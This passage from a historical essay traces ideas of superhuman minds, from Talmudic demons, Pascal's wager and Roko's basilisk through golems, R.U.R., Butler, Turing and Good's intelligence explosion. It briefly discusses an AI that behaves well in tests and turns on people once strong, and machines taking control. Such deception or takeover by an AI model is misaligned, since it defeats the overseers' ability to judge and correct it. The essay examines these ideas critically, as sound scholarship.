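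The Babylonian Talmud (*Gittin* 68) tells a story about an impostor. King Solomon may not use iron tools on the stones of the Temple, so he needs the *shamir*, a creature that can split rock. Only Asmodeus, the king of the demons, knows where to find it. Solomon's servant Benaiah gets Asmodeus drunk and binds him with a chain that bears God's name. On the way to Jerusalem, the demon laughs at a man ordering shoes to last seven years, because the man has less than seven days to live.

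After the Temple is finished, Solomon asks what makes demons superior to people. Asmodeus offers to show him if Solomon will unchain him and lend him his ring. He hurls Solomon hundreds of miles away and takes his place on the throne. Solomon goes begging from door to door, insisting that he was king in Jerusalem. The rabbis reason that a madman would not stick to one delusion, so they start asking questions. Benaiah says that the king no longer sends for him. The king's wives say that he comes to them at forbidden times and keeps his feet covered, which is suspicious because demons have feet like a rooster's. The rabbis give Solomon a ring and a chain with God's name on them, and Asmodeus flies away when he sees Solomon.

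The rabbis compare what several people have noticed and look for what Asmodeus is hiding. They don't try to outwit him, since he knows far more than they do. The method succeeds because he is a careless impostor and has left the witnesses alone. The chain had also restrained him, until Solomon took it off out of curiosity.

In the *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes supposed that a demon of the greatest power and cunning was deceiving him about everything. He could still be sure that he existed, since the demon couldn't deceive someone who didn't exist. To recover his other beliefs, he argued that there is a perfect God, who would not deceive him, because wanting to deceive is a sign of malice or weakness. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that this was circular, since Descartes relied on clear reasoning to prove that God exists and on God to guarantee clear reasoning. Even if the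 argument works, it gives no reason to trust a mind that is much better than ours but not perfect.

In a 2015 article for *Minds and Machines*, the legal scholar John Danaher compared Bostrom's case for AI risk with a defence of belief in God. Bostrom had argued that an AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good aims. "Sceptical theists" argue that apparently pointless suffering is poor evidence against God, because God may have reasons that people can't see. In both cases, people can infer little about the greater mind's aims from what they observe. Danaher thought the parallel was either a sign that Bostrom's reasoning had gone too far or a further reason to share his fears. Judging an AI's aims is somewhat easier than judging a demon's was, since engineers can copy a system, rerun it in different conditions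 and examine its inner workings.

### Obeying and appeasing

Plato's *Euthyphro* is about whether power or wisdom gives anyone a right to obedience. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer, and he is sure that this is pious. He defines the pious as what the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so the same act could be both pious and impious, and Euthyphro changes his definition to what *all* the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Neither answer implies that a god is right because it is powerful. If the gods love the pious because it is pious, the standard doesn't depend on them, and they are at most good informants about it. If it is pious because they love it, then cruelty would be pious if they happened to love cruelty.

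Blaise Pascal gave a self-interested reason to believe in God in the *Pensées*, published in 1670, after his death. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and if not, they lose little. So if the probability *p* that God exists is greater than zero, the expected gain is *p* × ∞, which is infinite and outweighs any finite loss. Pascal knew that people can't believe at will, and he advised doubters to go to Mass and take holy water until they came to believe.

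Denis Diderot replied that an imam could make the same argument. If some other god would punish Pascal's converts for ever, the wager has an infinite possible loss as well as an infinite possible gain, and its expected value is undefined. Even without that other god, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also has an infinite expected value, since half of infinity is still infinity, so the argument doesn't favour belief over tossing the coin.

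*Roko's basilisk* replaces God with an AI that doesn't exist yet. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko imagined a future superintelligence that wanted to do as much good as possible. Since more people would die with every day of delay, it would want people in the past to have built it sooner. It might therefore punish those who knew it could exist but didn't help build it, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. It couldn't change the past, but people who foresaw the punishment might help to avoid it. The name comes from the legendary reptile that kills people who look at it, because only those who have heard the argument are supposed to be at risk. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which made the argument much better known.

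There are several standard objections. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or not, so punishing them would use up resources and gain nothing. The threat could matter only if people could predict the AI's behaviour accurately, and nobody can do that for a mind that nobody has designed. People can also decide never to give in to such threats, and an AI that expected this would have no reason to make them. Diderot's objection applies too, because a different AI might punish those who *did* help. The basilisk is weaker than Pascal's wager in one respect, because people can avoid the danger by not building it, whereas Pascal's God exists or not regardless of how anyone bets.

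### Bostrom's cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives moral and self-interested reasons for deferring to greater powers. The "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be alien civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or God. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. An infinite universe, for example, would presumably contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. The host may have norms, as clubs and countries do. If so, he argues, people have reason to respect them and to make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen" that is modest, cooperative and law-abiding.

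The argument depends mostly on whether the existence of such norms is a reason to respect them. Bostrom suggests, among other things, that the host's norms might be part of what morality *is*. Socrates's question applies here, since a cruel host's norms would then make cruelty right. Bostrom allows that morality might depend on an idealised version of the norms, but then something other than the host's actual preferences would have to make one version better than another.

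He also suggests that the host might know better than we do. Its members far surpass us in almost every other field, so there is little reason to expect our species to be more reliable about moral truth. This is in tension with the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom himself allowed that a mind could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp moral facts. A host that did grasp them might not care about them, in which case its norms would reflect what its members want rather than what they know to be right.

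His everyday examples are more persuasive. A passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else has asked for it, and a guest should follow the house rules even if they seem odd. But the passenger and the guest know what the others want, and their behaviour affects people nearby. The cosmic host has asked for nothing, and some of its members may be too far away for anything we do to affect them.

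The self-interested reason is stronger if we live in a simulation, because its operators could reward or punish us directly. A host beyond physical reach could influence us only through our guesses about what it would reward. The basilisk is supposed to work the same way, though Bostrom has cooperation in mind, not torture. Different hosts might also want opposite things. Bostrom accepts that the host's members could be in conflict, but he thinks they might still favour a common norm, as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator. He adds that the host may judge how people reach a decision as well as the decision itself, and that "Game theory may be morally suspect." If so, obeying the host out of calculation might offend it.

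The LessWrong essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens would want and whether they would come to think alike. Lincoln Cannon draws a religious conclusion in *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024). Cannon thinks it incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists, and treats Bostrom's paper as the latest evidence for this. Under Bostrom's definition, though, the host must be powerful but need not be good.

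This matters because deferring to the host could do great harm. Bostrom notes that if the host consists mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' intentions, and such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, it may prefer that we fail to align ours. He doesn't recommend acting on that preference, and he says the paper leaves out many relevant considerations. His safer advice is to build a superintelligence that cooperates with others and is content with limited resources. People would have good reason to do this even if they were alone in the universe.

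## What did stories of artificial servants warn about?

Unlike angels and demons, most artificial beings in old stories don't know more than the people who deal with them. They are strong or beautiful, they usually do what their makers intended, and many can't speak. When a story ends badly, the servant's intelligence is rarely the cause.

### Hephaestus's workshop

In Book 18 of the *Iliad*, the sea goddess Thetis visits Hephaestus and finds him making twenty tripods, or three-legged stands. In the translation on Perseus, the tripods have golden wheels so they can roll into the gods' assembly by themselves when he wishes, and come home again. He is still forging the rivets for their handles. In *Did Homer invent A.I.?*, Liveley (2020) remarks that this much mechanical detail is unusual. Other ancient fictions include a table that comes when called and a ladle that fills itself, but they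 typically don't explain how anyone built these things.

Hephaestus's golden attendants are much cleverer than the tripods, but how clever depends on the translation. In History Today's *Tyrants and Robots in Ancient Greece*, the historian Adrienne Mayor credits them with divine knowledge and calls them the first AI in Western literature. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014) quotes a translation that gives them "all the learning of the immortals". In Seba.Health's *The Iliad 18.410–423*, the gods have given them only "cunning handiwork", which is closer to the Greek *erga* ("works") and would make them skilled craftswomen rather than superhuman minds. In the scene, they only help their lame master to walk.

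Hephaestus also made Talos, whom Zeus gave to King Minos of Crete. Talos marches round the island three times a day. He throws boulders at ships, and he can heat his bronze body red-hot and crush people against his chest. A single tube of ichor, the fluid in the veins of the gods, runs from his head to his foot, where a bolt seals it. The sorceress Medea destroys him by getting the bolt out. Talos never disobeys anyone, and he threatens Jason's crew because he is doing his job.

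Pandora also does what she was made to do. Zeus wants to punish people for accepting stolen fire, so he has Hephaestus make a beautiful woman and sends her to earth with a jar of evils. Epimetheus marries her despite his brother's warning, and she opens the jar. Mayor reads her as a product carrying out Zeus's design, which the familiar picture of an overly curious girl leaves out. Cuomo (2026) is more cautious, saying in *Futures Past*, a review of recent books on ancient technology, that Pandora's own intentions remain opaque.

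Mayor concludes that the danger comes from the owner. The harmful devices in these myths belong to tyrants, and some real tyrants copied the idea. According to the historian Polybius, Nabis of Sparta had a mechanical replica of his wife with spikes hidden under its clothes. When a guest refused to hand over his property, Nabis used levers to make the replica hug him. Mayor's conclusion is a warning about misuse, and it fits Talos and Pandora well.

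The story of Jason and the dragon's teeth comes closest to depicting a loss of control. Jason sows the teeth, and they grow into soldiers who can only attack and whom nobody can command. But the soldiers are stupid, so Jason defeats them by throwing a stone among them, which makes them kill one another.

### The talking heads

Tedium (2022) traces the first story of a brazen head, a metal head that answers questions, to the chronicler William of Malmesbury in about 1125. The story is about Gerbert of Aurillac, a scholar who became Pope Sylvester II and had died more than a century earlier. In the passage that Strange History (2018) quotes, Gerbert casts the head when the planets are in the right positions. It speaks only when spoken to, and answers truthfully with yes or no. When Gerbert asks, it tells him that he will be pope and that he will not die before he sings mass in Jerusalem. He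 feels safe until he says mass in a church in Rome that is also called Jerusalem, and falls fatally ill.

Later writers gave similar devices to other scholars. Mental Floss recounts that Albertus Magnus, the teacher of Thomas Aquinas, supposedly spent thirty years on a brass man that could answer any question. In the best-known version, Aquinas smashes it. The bishop Robert Grosseteste was asleep when his artificial head spoke, as was the friar Roger Bacon in Robert Greene's play *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay*, from about 1590. In the play, Bacon works on the head for seven years, then leaves a servant to watch it while he sleeps. The head says "Time is", then "Time was", but the servant doesn't think either is worth waking Bacon for. The head then says "Time is past", and a hammer appears and breaks it. Gerbert misunderstands his head and Bacon sleeps through what his says, but neither head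 turns on its maker.

The heads are the main exception among artificial servants because they know more than the people who made them, but it is doubtful that the knowledge is their own. Patheos' *Whence AI Apostle Ron?* (2025) draws on the historian Elly Truitt, who found that for most of the Middle Ages people explained such devices by demons or by the secret science of the stars. If a demon speaks through the head, the maker has only built a way to communicate with a superior mind that already existed. So even these stories mostly don't describe people building a mind greater than their own.

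Truitt also found that Latin Christians thought of automata as foreign. Gerbert had studied in Spain and knew Arabic science, which made him an easy target for suspicion. He also built a clock and a pair of hydraulic organs, as Gulizia (2016) notes in a review of Truitt's book *Medieval Robots*. The legend warned people more about where a scholar got his learning than about what he built with it.

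Some medieval stories of automata carried no warning. In an interview with Omnia, Truitt describes four golden figures in the *Roman de Troie*, a French poem of about 1165. They watch everyone at the Trojan court and check their clothes, manners and thoughts. One uses secret hand signals to tell people how to behave better. This was supposed to be reassuring, because courtiers would not embarrass themselves and rulers would know nobody was plotting.

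### The golem

The golem became a dangerous servant late in its history, and in the Talmud it isn't a servant at all. In *Sanhedrin* 65b, translated in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), the sage Rava says that the righteous could create a world if they wished, citing Isaiah's line that sins separate people from God. Rava then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Zeira realises that a colleague made him and tells him to return to his dust. The man shows how close to God a holy person can come, but his silence marks the limit. A prayer book of 1560, excerpted on Sefaria, explains that people can learn to make a creature, but only God can give it speech.

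In the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, writes that "golem" became the fixed name for an artificial creature only in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, among Jewish pietists in Germany. They shaped a figure from untouched soil and walked round it, combining the letters of the alphabet with the name of God. To undo the work, they walked the other way and reversed the letters. Scholem thought the ritual was symbolic and produced a state of ecstasy, and he found no early source in which the golem had any practical use.

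Moshe Idel re-examined Scholem's texts, added many others, and disagrees with him on some points. In the entry, he says that Arabic magic had similar recipes before the German pietists did. In the introduction to *Golem*, published in Spanish by Siruela, he prefers to call the practice a technique rather than a ritual. He also says that medieval sages felt close enough to God to create with confidence, whereas modern people fear their own creative powers. Idel reports that Scholem thought the idea of a dangerous golem might date only from the seventeenth century.

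In one of the older legends, the golem of Ben Sira can speak, and it warns against worshipping idols and asks to be destroyed. The danger in that story is that people will revere what they have made.

From the fifteenth century, popular legends among German Jews portrayed the golem as a servant. In *The Golem*, Scholem and Gelbin (2021) date the later versions.

| Date | Version | What the golem does | How it ends |
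|---|---|---|---|
| 1674 | Letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian poet, about Rabbi Elias of Chelm | Does housework and grows every day | Falls on Elias as he tries to stop it, and crushes him |
| Early 18th century | Rabbi Jacob Emden's account of the same golem | Grows to a huge size | Slaps its maker, who survives |
| 1830s onwards | Jewish writers in Prague, about Rabbi Judah Loew | Does everyday tasks | Gets out of control |
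| 1846 | Leopold Weisel, in a collection of Prague tales | Works as an automaton that Loew, a "skilled mechanic", has built | Loew is unharmed |
| 1909 | Yudl Rosenberg, who passed his book off as an old manuscript | Protects Jews from accusations of ritual murder | Loew puts it to rest when the danger is over |

Even in the 1674 account, the golem doesn't rebel. It grows too big and kills Elias by falling on him. Emden and his father, who were descendants of Elias, discussed whether a golem could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer, a question about its status rather than its safety, and decided that it could not.

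Loew lived in the sixteenth century, but Scholem found no basis for the story in Loew's life or the years around it. He thought storytellers moved the legend from Elias to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century. Writers developed the story of the disobedient golem of Prague in the industrial era, too recently for it to be an ancient warning.

### Frankenstein's creature and Čapek's robots

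Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) comes closer to depicting a superhuman mind. Victor Frankenstein makes a creature that is bigger and stronger than a person. In the Taipei Times, the historian Stephen Mihm calls it "hyper-intelligent" because it quickly teaches itself to speak, read poetry and understand human feelings. But it apparently can't build itself a companion, so it has to ask Victor to make one. Victor begins, then destroys the second creature because he fears that the pair would breed and threaten humanity. The first creature then kills his friend and his bride. Victor chases it to the Arctic and dies there, and the creature leaves, promising to burn itself.

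As Barthelmess and Furbach point out, the creature in *Frankenstein* does not start out violent. It turns to murder because people reject it, so the book warns at least as much about neglecting a creation as about making one.

Mihm thinks a destructive golem from Prague probably influenced Shelley, but this is unlikely because the Prague tales Gelbin discusses begin in the 1830s, after Shelley published *Frankenstein*. She could have known the golem of Chelm, which Jakob Grimm had described in print in 1808, or an older oral tale. Gelbin says scholars still argue about whether Shelley drew on golem stories or influenced them.

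The influence on Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* is much clearer, since Čapek said that "the Robot is the Golem made flesh by mass production". A factory makes the robots as cheap labour. They are made of living tissue, not metal, and *Religion and the Robot* (Rosenfeld, 1966) notes that people would now call them androids. They revolt after one of the factory's scientists makes some of them more like people, and they kill every human but one.

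The robots in the play win because there are so many of them and people have come to depend on their work. Mihm writes that they realise they are superior to their makers. The robots do believe this, but early in the play the factory's manager explains that they have superb memories and never think of anything new, and the ending supports him. The robots can't reproduce, and somebody has burned the formula for making them, so they beg the last human to rediscover it. He can't, but two robots then fall in love, and he sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

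### Servants as slaves

Some historians think these stories are really about slavery. In a passage of the *Politics* that the Stanford Humanities Center quotes, Aristotle imagines tools that do their own work on command, like Hephaestus's tripods, and says that masters would then have no need of slaves. Cuomo finds the case for reading automata as slaves quite strong, and adds that Plato compares the moving statues of the mythical craftsman Daedalus to runaway slaves. The classicist Ruth Bielfeldt is reluctant to read automata this way. Truitt stresses that the people who imagined and built automata lived in slave-holding societies, and sees in automata a wish for total control over a servant.

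In a chapter of *AI Narratives* on Renaissance artificial slaves, Kevin LaGrandeur argues that makers wanted such servants to extend their own power but risked ending up at the servants' mercy. "Enslaved Minds", Kanta Dihal's chapter in the same book, is about revolt. Dihal argues that people who lived in ease usually did so by making an underclass work for them. Giving machines minds, unlike giving them muscle power, raises the same kind of moral problem. If human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too.

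This reading works best for *R.U.R.*, whose robots are effectively slaves. It works less well for Pandora, who is a weapon, or for Rava's silent man, who does no work. It also limits what we can learn about machines from the stories. The robots revolt for the same reasons people do, and a machine might have no such reasons. Even then, the play would be a good criticism of how masters treat human beings.

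### Were they early AI?

Mayor writes that Medea exploited the "coding" of the soldiers who grew from dragon's teeth, and that Talos was "programmed" to spot strangers. No ancient writer mentions a program, so part of the likeness to modern machines comes from Mayor's wording. The classicist Ahuvia Kahane considers it anachronistic to find robots and cyborgs in Homer, according to *Artificial intelligence in Greek and Roman epic* (2025), a review of the book containing Kahane's chapter. In the same book, Alessandro Giardini argues that Homer's automata are harbingers of AI.

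Mayor has answered two versions of this objection. Some philosophers hold that ancient people couldn't have imagined technology beyond what they had, and other scholars assume that gods or magic brought all these beings to life, as in the story of Adam (Mayor, 2019, *Gods and Robots*). Mayor replies in Rorotoko's *Who first imagined robots?* that the poets describe beings who were "made, not born", built with the tools and methods of human craftsmen. That is convincing for tripods with rivets, and Aristotle's remark shows that at least one ancient reader thought of them as labour-saving tools. It is much less convincing for Pandora, because Hesiod says that Hephaestus moulded her from earth and water, much like the making of Adam. Buozis (2020), in *Review of Gods and Robots*, says that many scholars of the ancient world may reject so broad a definition of technology, and Gee (2019), in another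 review, complains that the book contains almost nothing about real ancient engineering.

Other historians ask what automata meant to the people who described them. Gulizia praises Minsoo Kang's history of European automata for tracing how that meaning changed. In the seventeenth century, a clockwork figure could stand for God's orderly universe, but by the late eighteenth century "automaton" was an insult for someone who didn't think. In tenth-century Constantinople, the emperor's throne had roaring mechanical lions to impress foreign visitors. Liudprand of Cremona, an envoy who saw the throne in 949, pretended not to be very surprised.

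Truitt defends a more modest kind of continuity in *Intelligent Artifice* (2026), an introduction to four essays on the long history of AI. Truitt finds that earlier writers also connected artificial minds with deception and hopes of liberation, and used automata to test the limits of being human. People can share these concerns without imagining the same machines.

Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, compared computers with the golem in 1965, when he named an Israeli computer the Golem of Rehovoth. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had also compared machines with the golem a year earlier. Scholem said that the old golem depended on combinations of the twenty-two Hebrew letters, and the new one on combinations of 0 and 1. The comparison doesn't require the medieval mystics to have been trying to build a computer, and Scholem knew they weren't.

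## When did people start to expect superhuman minds to be evolved or built?

The mystics and poets who described artificial servants rarely expected anyone to build a mind greater than a human one. Educated Europeans believed in greater minds, but thought God had already made them and permanently fixed their rank. But in 1965 a statistician wrote that engineers would probably build a superhuman mind before the end of the century.

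### The great chain of being

The historian Arthur Lovejoy's *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) is the standard account of the older view, which ranked all beings. Lovejoy found three assumptions behind the ranking: that God creates every kind of thing that can exist, that neighbouring kinds differ only slightly, and that some kinds are more perfect than others. Together these gave people a reason to believe in superhuman minds without relying on the Bible. John Locke argued in 1689 that we are much further from God than from the lowest creature, so there are probably far more kinds of being above us than below.

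Alexander Pope put a similar thought into verse in *An Essay on Man* (1733–34). In the poem, superior beings admired Isaac Newton for working out the laws of nature, and "shew'd a Newton as we shew an Ape". Pope wanted readers to be humble about human reason. He didn't suggest that people might one day become superior beings or make them.

Immanuel Kant quoted these lines in his *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), so the influence is certain in this case. Kant moved the superior beings to other planets. Earlier writers had put creatures there too, but Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, notes that Christiaan Huygens, for one, pictured them as much like life on Earth. Kant made them differ in intelligence because he thought that minds depend on bodies, that coarse matter makes thinking sluggish, and that planets further from the Sun consist of lighter matter.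 He concluded that the inhabitants of Saturn should be cleverer than we are and would see Newton as an ape. Those of Mercury should be duller and would see even a person whom Kant considered ignorant as a Newton.

The physics was wrong, but these Saturnians have bodies, unlike angels, and are cleverer than us for a natural reason. Their rank still depends on how far their planet is from the Sun.

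### How the ranking began to move

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues in an essay for Literary Hub that people could not imagine a superhuman mind in the modern sense until they had the idea of evolution. Nobody who believed in the chain of being expected plants to turn into animals, or people into angels. Naturalists such as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck then suggested that species grow more complex over time, and Charles Darwin brought such speculation to the public in 1859. Chiang thinks that only then could people see humanity as one stage in a process that might continue, and imagine something "more than human without being supernatural".

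Kant's Saturnians are a counterexample to the last part, since they are natural and superior to humans, and Kant described them a century before Darwin's book. The chain was also less static than Chiang says. Lovejoy showed that some eighteenth-century writers had turned it from an inventory of what exists into a programme that nature carries out over time. In 1769 the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet imagined a future in which people have moved to a better home and left their rank to the apes and elephants, who might produce a Newton of their own.

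Bonnet thought God had planned all of this in advance, whereas Darwin's theory needed no plan. It also removed an old reason for thinking that a lesser mind can't produce a greater one, which was the view of many philosophers that a cause must be at least as perfect as its effect. The critic Robert MacKenzie complained in 1868 that if Darwin was right, to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". MacKenzie thought this was absurd, but some people who later tried to build thinking machines relied on it.

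As Chiang points out, Darwin stressed that evolution branches and has no goal, but most people took it for steady progress. The expectation that something better must come after us comes more from this popular version than from Darwin's theory, which did not predict anything superhuman.

### Butler's machines

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English settler who had read Darwin soon after he arrived. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life that is developing much faster than plants or animals ever did. Butler argues that people's choices shape machines as natural selection shapes animals. He traces the watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and suggests that clocks may one day die out as the great reptiles did. He writes that "we are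 ourselves creating our own successors" as rulers of the earth.

Butler doesn't clearly describe these successors as clever. He says that a "self-regulating, self-acting power" will do for them what intellect has done for us, and he admires their calm and self-control more than their thinking. They don't design one another either. He expects people to go on building, feeding and repairing them, and expects the machines to treat us kindly for the same reason that we look after horses and dogs. But he adds that our taste for meat has, on the whole, made sheep and cattle happier, which suggests that we shouldn't take his reassurance at face value. He ends by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately, and says that being unable to do so would prove they are already slaves.

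Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, describe how Butler changed his mind about machines. In a letter of 1865 he described them as extra limbs that make people more capable. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he feared that they lived off people like parasites and would leave the human body weak and useless. The novel is about a country that has destroyed its advanced machines after reading a treatise against them. In the treatise, Butler answers the objection that machines aren't conscious by saying that a mollusc isn't very conscious either, and that machines have advanced a great deal in a few hundred years, while conscious beings have had perhaps twenty million years. This argument relies only on the speed of progress, and gives no reason to think that machines are becoming conscious rather than just becoming better machines.

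*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) calls these chapters a satire of Darwin's theory. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, regretting that reviewers had thought he meant to make Darwin look absurd. He was certainly joking about something, but it is hard to say how much of the prediction he believed.

Other Victorians had similar ideas, and not all of them came from Butler. In a paper read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a machine with a brain made of wheels and bands. Whenever two wheels turned together, the band between them tightened, so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. It might also make copies of itself that varied slightly, and the copies best at finding fuel would last longest. The paper wasn't published until 1994, so its likeness to later learning machines isn't a sign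 of influence.

In George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book (1879), the narrator fears that machines will learn to repair and reproduce themselves while people waste away. Butler had argued that machines might become conscious, but Eliot's narrator supposes that they might surpass us without being conscious. Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*, though Taylor and Dorin say the truth is more complicated. Eliot's narrator says only that such ideas seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs".

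### Superhuman people

J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) is, according to Chiang, generally considered the first fiction about superhuman intelligence. The second reason Chiang gives for its date is that people had begun to measure minds. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton was the first to suggest that mental ability could be quantified, and in the 1880s and 1890s he timed people's reactions to gauge it. By 1905 Alfred Binet had a questionnaire for testing children. Once intelligence is a quantity, it is easy to imagine somebody with more of it than anyone has ever had. Locke and Pope had ranked whole kinds of being rather than individuals.

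The wonder of the title is Victor Stott, whose father, a famous cricketer, wanted a boy without any habits so that he could train him from scratch. Victor turns out to be a genius with an enormous head. A landowner named Challis lends him his library and warns him that ignorant people can always fall back on force. Victor ignores the warning and dies young. Chiang notes that later authors also tended to kill such characters early, because it is hard to show what somebody far cleverer than the author would do. Olaf Stapledon certainly knew Beresford's book, since his *Odd John* (1935), about another superhuman child, mentions Victor as if he had really lived.

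Stapledon had already described superhuman minds made on purpose. In *Last and First Men* (1930), a history of the next two billion years, a species descended from ours grows the Great Brains, living brains so large that each needs its own building. The Brains outthink their makers, enslave them and kill nearly all of them. Then they conclude that intellect without a normal body can't grasp what is worth wanting, and they design a better-balanced species to replace themselves.

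A year earlier, the scientist J. D. Bernal had seriously forecast something similar in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and expected people to replace their bodies part by part with machinery, and eventually to link their brains and think as one. This is an early example of what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. Butler's letter of 1865 also describes machines as extensions of the body. Taylor and Dorin note the similarity but don't give evidence that Bernal had read the letter.

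Magazine writers, meanwhile, imagined machines that design other machines. Taylor and Dorin describe S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), whose machines learn to design their own offspring, and John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932). In Campbell's story, Earth's machines design a superintelligent machine to stop an alien invasion. That machine leads to a better one, and so on, until the last of the series defeats the invaders, by which time no people are left.

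### Turing reads Butler

The best evidence of influence in this history concerns Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* as a young man. He listed its machine chapters in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, and named the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme.

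In the talk, Turing supposes that thinking machines are possible and asks what would follow. He expects that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He says we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In another broadcast that year, he compares the danger to being overtaken by pigs or rats. He says those animals would need millions of years to evolve that far, but the machines, if they came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

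In the 1950 paper, Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine", changing it, and keeping the changes that an experimenter judged to be improvements. He compared the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, and hoped that an intelligent experimenter would make the process faster than survival of the fittest. This was a deliberate version of the machine breeding that Butler had said people were doing unintentionally.

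Gonçalves reads Turing's talk of machines taking control as irony with a serious purpose. He thinks Turing was mocking intellectuals who valued their own superiority, and hoped that machines anyone could teach would spread power more widely. This reading fits Turing's remark that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but it doesn't show that he thought a takeover impossible. Turing's mother said only that Butler's *Erewhon* "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. The documents show where he got his picture of the takeover, but they are weaker evidence of where he got the idea of building such a machine.

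### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, they also discussed intelligent machines during that time. Butler's ideas could plausibly have reached Good through Turing, but Good told an interviewer in 1996 that artificial neural networks, machines loosely modelled on the brain, had moved him to write.

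IBM had asked Good to assess one of these, the perceptron. Barrat dates the request to 1960, but Good had already lectured on the subject at IBM in December 1958. In the published lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good proposes research along the lines MacKenzie had thought absurd. He favours starting with random connections, partly because this might solve some problems of design "by simply evading them".

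The lecture also contains the first version of Good's famous argument. Once people have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so people must above all give the machines the aim of serving them. Good suspected that an artificial brain would be of little use until it was near a "critical size". If so, the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because that would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

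John von Neumann had used similar words in lectures in 1949, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012). He said that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, but that above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine building a more complex one. Good may have heard of this. But the lectures did not appear in print until 1966, and both men could have taken the words from nuclear physics, so the similar wording does not show that von Neumann influenced Good.

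Good gave the full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has five steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
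5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first step is a definition and the second is hard to deny, so the third follows. The fourth requires a machine that can design something better than *itself*, but the third establishes only that it designs better than people do. If the machine is the best that people could build, a better designer should be able to improve on it, provided that an improvement is possible.

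Even then, the improvements might shrink. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20, however many redesigns there are. For an explosion, the gains must stay large and come quickly, and their speed depends on how long each new machine takes to design and build. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his premises don't establish that.

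Good did answer two objections. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a person, because it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one that cost twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent, though he gave no evidence for the figure. The second objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would then lose its own job. Good answered that the machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment.

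The fifth step requires the machine to be fairly obedient already, before it has told us how to control it. Good knew that things could go badly. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain". He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1998, in a biographical note that Barrat found, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

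Good thought it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and remarked that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." This shows that he had found the idea in such stories. He doesn't name them, so we can't say whether Campbell's was among them. Good added an argument that people could examine and reject.

### Lem and Vinge

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem raised a doubt about the fourth step in *Golem XIV* (1981). Golem is a military supercomputer that loses interest in war and lectures to people about their place in nature. It says that minds come in levels separated by gaps, and that a mind can't tell what the next level will be like and may destroy itself trying to reach it. These levels resemble the ranks of the great chain, except that a mind can climb them. The computer's name refers to the golem legend, but the likeness to the chain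 may be a coincidence.

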